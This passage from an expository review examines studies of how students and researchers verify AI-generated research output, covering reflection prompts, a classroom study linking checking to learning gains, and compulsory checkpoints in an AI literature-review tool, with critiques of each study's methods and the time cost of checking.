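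There is little evidence that the prompts made students check more. Prompted students opened one more source on average, but a rough 95% interval runs from one fewer to three more. They also asked more questions, so they had more answers to check. They opened about 0.60 sources per question, compared with about 0.65 in the other group.

This may be because the comprehension prompt was the only one in the table that told students to look at the sources. It was also the prompt that the most students couldn't remember seeing. The researcher sent it when a student stopped typing and scrolling, and Singh and colleagues suggest that some of these students were deep in thought and overlooked it. A prompt that arrived with each answer and named one source to open might have worked better.

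The prompts seem to have worked partly by keeping students from stopping early. Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 who had them. Four of those six had entered a single query, the essay topic itself, and thought that the first answer told them enough. Without those four, the average for the group without prompts rises to about 5.1 queries, so the four account for roughly two fifths of the gap between the groups. A summary probably does the most damage when students stop after one answer, so preventing that would be worthwhile even if nobody opened an extra source.

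Students found the prompt about missing perspectives the most helpful. One realised that Perplexity had given only positive points, and went back to ask for negative ones. If the question were whether later school start times improve exam results, the same prompt might lead a student to search for trials that found no benefit. But the student has to work out which perspective is missing. The experiment also counted topics without testing whether students ended up with a more accurate view of the evidence.

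Some students didn't respond to the prompts as the researchers intended. When asked for a summary, one had Perplexity write it. Others ignored prompts that appeared while they were writing a note. Students who were confident in their thinking or search strategy tended to see less value in the prompts, although confident people may be the ones who need them.

Ren's experiment with short tasks provides better evidence that reflection reduces over-reliance. Students who first had to answer questions about their reasoning accepted fewer of ChatGPT's mistakes. The tasks had known answers, but none required a literature search.

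### Did checking help students learn?

A study of climate lessons appears to show that checking helps. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) divided 270 secondary students, by whole classes, into three groups of 90. All three studied how a community should respond to worsening climate impacts. One group investigated the question with an AI assistant, another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the third had ordinary lessons.

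The assistant asked questions, pressed students for evidence and raised counter-arguments, but its instructions stopped it from making the decision. Students also had a briefing on how to check its claims against a supplied set of sources. Everyone completed worksheets before and after the lessons, and markers scored them on seven steps of decision-making, for a total of 7 to 28 points. The AI group gained 6.0 points on average, the group with printed questions 4.6 and the group with ordinary lessons 2.6.

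Students in the AI group sent about 20 messages each and checked a claim against the sources about eight times. The number of checks correlated with the gain in score at 0.52, so differences in checking could account statistically for about 27% of the variation in gains (0.52²). Gousopoulos writes that students who "interrogated and verified the AI more learned more", which accurately describes the pattern but doesn't establish that the checking caused the learning.

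Hard-working students probably check more and also learn more from any lesson. Students who already understand the subject may find it easier to spot claims worth checking. Another reason to doubt that checking caused the gains is that the total number of messages students sent in the study correlated with gains almost as strongly (0.50). A student who sends more messages gets more claims to check, so both counts could reflect how much the student took part.

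A partial correlation would help to separate them. It estimates how checking relates to gains among students who sent the same number of messages:

$$r_{cg\cdot m}=\frac{r_{cg}-r_{mg}\,r_{cm}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mg}^2)(1-r_{cm}^2)}}$$

Here $c$ stands for checks, $m$ for messages and $g$ for gains. Gousopoulos reports $r_{cg}$ and $r_{mg}$ but not $r_{cm}$, the correlation between checks and messages. The partial correlation would be about 0.23 if $r_{cm}$ were 0.8, and about 0.60 if it were 0. Even at 0.60, diligence and prior knowledge would remain possible explanations.

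Comparing the three groups doesn't isolate the effect of checking either. Every student in the AI group had the briefing on checking, so the group's advantage combines the effects of the briefing, the assistant's questions and everything else that differed between the classes. A group of 90 is also probably only a few classes, so one good teacher could noticeably affect its results. To isolate the effect of checking, a researcher would have to give all the students the same assistant and require a randomly chosen half to verify a set number of claims.

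Gousopoulos also reports that no student met the threshold for over-reliance. But the study logged only how many messages students sent and how often they checked, so it can't show whether they believed anything false. None of the 1,890 ratings (270 students on seven steps) was lower after the lessons than before. Ordinary inconsistency in marking would usually lower a few, so the markers may have known which worksheets came second.

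### Compulsory checkpoints in a literature review

Students in the Texas experiment could ignore a prompt and carry on, but CoSLR, a system for conducting systematic reviews with AI, requires users to confirm each stage before the next one begins. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the responses of 63 people who tried it, the same group whose trust ratings were discussed earlier in comparing researchers with other people.

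The user describes a topic, and language models draft the review's objectives, research questions and a Boolean search string, all of which the user can edit. The search runs only after the user approves it. The user then goes through the results, chooses the relevant papers and uploads them. The system answers questions about those papers and drafts a report, which the user must validate before exporting.

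These checkpoints are in sensible places. Two of them cover the selection of papers for the review, which users of an ordinary search agent may never see. But approving a search takes knowledge as well as attention. A student could carefully read a query for "school start time" and "exam results" without realising that many relevant papers use the term "academic achievement". The system adds synonyms, but a newcomer would struggle to judge whether the list was complete.

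The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, spent about 15 minutes each on a shortened version of the process. They then rated how far they trusted the summaries and reports without additional human checking, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high):

| Rating | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 22 | 34.9% |
| 3 | 22 | 34.9% |
| 1 or 2 | 19 | 30.2% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that compulsory checkpoints alone don't guarantee verification. That is very likely true, but the study hardly tests it. No participant completed a full review. The researchers planted no errors, and they used a questionnaire instead of observing whether people read what they approved. No comparison group used the same system without checkpoints, so we can't tell how much careless acceptance the checkpoints prevented, if any. In their ratings, about a third of participants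 reported being willing to rely on the output unchecked.

Even that reading is a little uncertain, because some participants may have taken the word "additional" to mean checking beyond the approvals they had just given. Someone who had edited the query and picked the papers could then reasonably give a rating of 4.

People who trusted the output more also expected the system to save them more time, though the correlation was modest (0.30). They hadn't done a whole review, so they were guessing, and the questionnaire had no option for "no time saved". Islam and colleagues sensibly treat the link as a sign of general enthusiasm for AI. If that interpretation is right, the users who most want to get through a checkpoint quickly may also see the least need for it.

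### Making people pause and making them think

Prompts and checkpoints both add friction, a deliberate obstacle between seeing an AI's output and accepting it. Stronger versions, called cognitive forcing, try to make people reason about the output before they can act on it. For example, a tool might have users give their own answer before it shows the AI's. Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations. People rated those designs as less useful than ones that let them act quickly.

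Islam and colleagues count their own checkpoints as cognitive forcing. That label seems too strong, since they acknowledge that a user can satisfy each checkpoint with a single confirmation, and clicking "approve" takes perhaps a second. They also take the system's favourable ratings (27 of the 63 people rated its usability highly) as a sign that checkpoints needn't make software unpleasant to use. But the checkpoints may have bothered so few people because they took so little effort.

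Software can require only actions it can detect, such as a click, a delay or some typed text, so it can't ensure that the user compared a claim with its source. Islam and colleagues propose stronger checkpoints that make users open a cited paper, or confirm particular claims against the evidence. These would come at the stages where a missed error would do the most harm, and they name the choice of papers and the final synthesis. This is a good idea, but they haven't tested it yet, and a user could still open a paper and close it unread.

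A checkpoint could instead require details found only in the source, such as how many pupils were in the trial and what the comparison group did. Someone who had to find those details would at least see the methods section. But they could give the question to another chatbot, much as the Texas student did with the summary.

Every such requirement costs time, and saving time is a large part of why people use these tools. Take the earlier example of a student who checks a few of a report's 40 citations, and suppose that each proper check takes five minutes. The table shows the chance that a random selection includes at least one citation that doesn't support its claim:

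| Citations checked | Time | If 20 of the 40 are bad | If 4 of the 40 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 minutes | 95% | 36% |
| 10 | 50 minutes | Over 99% | 70% |
| 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |

A checkpoint that required four checks would quickly expose a very bad report, but it would usually pass a fairly good one with four bad citations. The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that the same work would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, so AI would save 54 minutes on a task that takes an hour with it. Four extra checks would use up more than a third of that saving, and ten nearly all of it.

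*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google and its collaborators. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, and there was substantial demand for ways to verify its output. A few of those hours would be enough for a lot of checking, but the scientists said they mostly put the time into more research. The estimated saving may also be too high. According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told reporters that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity.

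The time spent checking is easier to justify if the checks concentrate on the claims that matter. Perhaps six of the 40 citations support the report's main conclusion, and checking those would take half an hour. Showing the source passage beside each claim would shorten this further, at least for simple facts. A student who has time for only one kind of check should normally choose this targeted one, because it is better for deciding whether to believe the conclusion. Checking a random sample of citations is better for estimating how reliable the whole report is.

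Neither kind of sample would reveal a trial that the search never found. To find such a trial, a checkpoint would have to change the search itself, for example by making the student run a second query for the opposite result before the report appears. A student who had asked about the benefits of later school start times would have to search for studies that found harm or no effect. This would take only a few minutes, and the Texas students' broader searches suggest that people will look further when something prompts them to. A trial could directly measure whether they would then change their conclusions.
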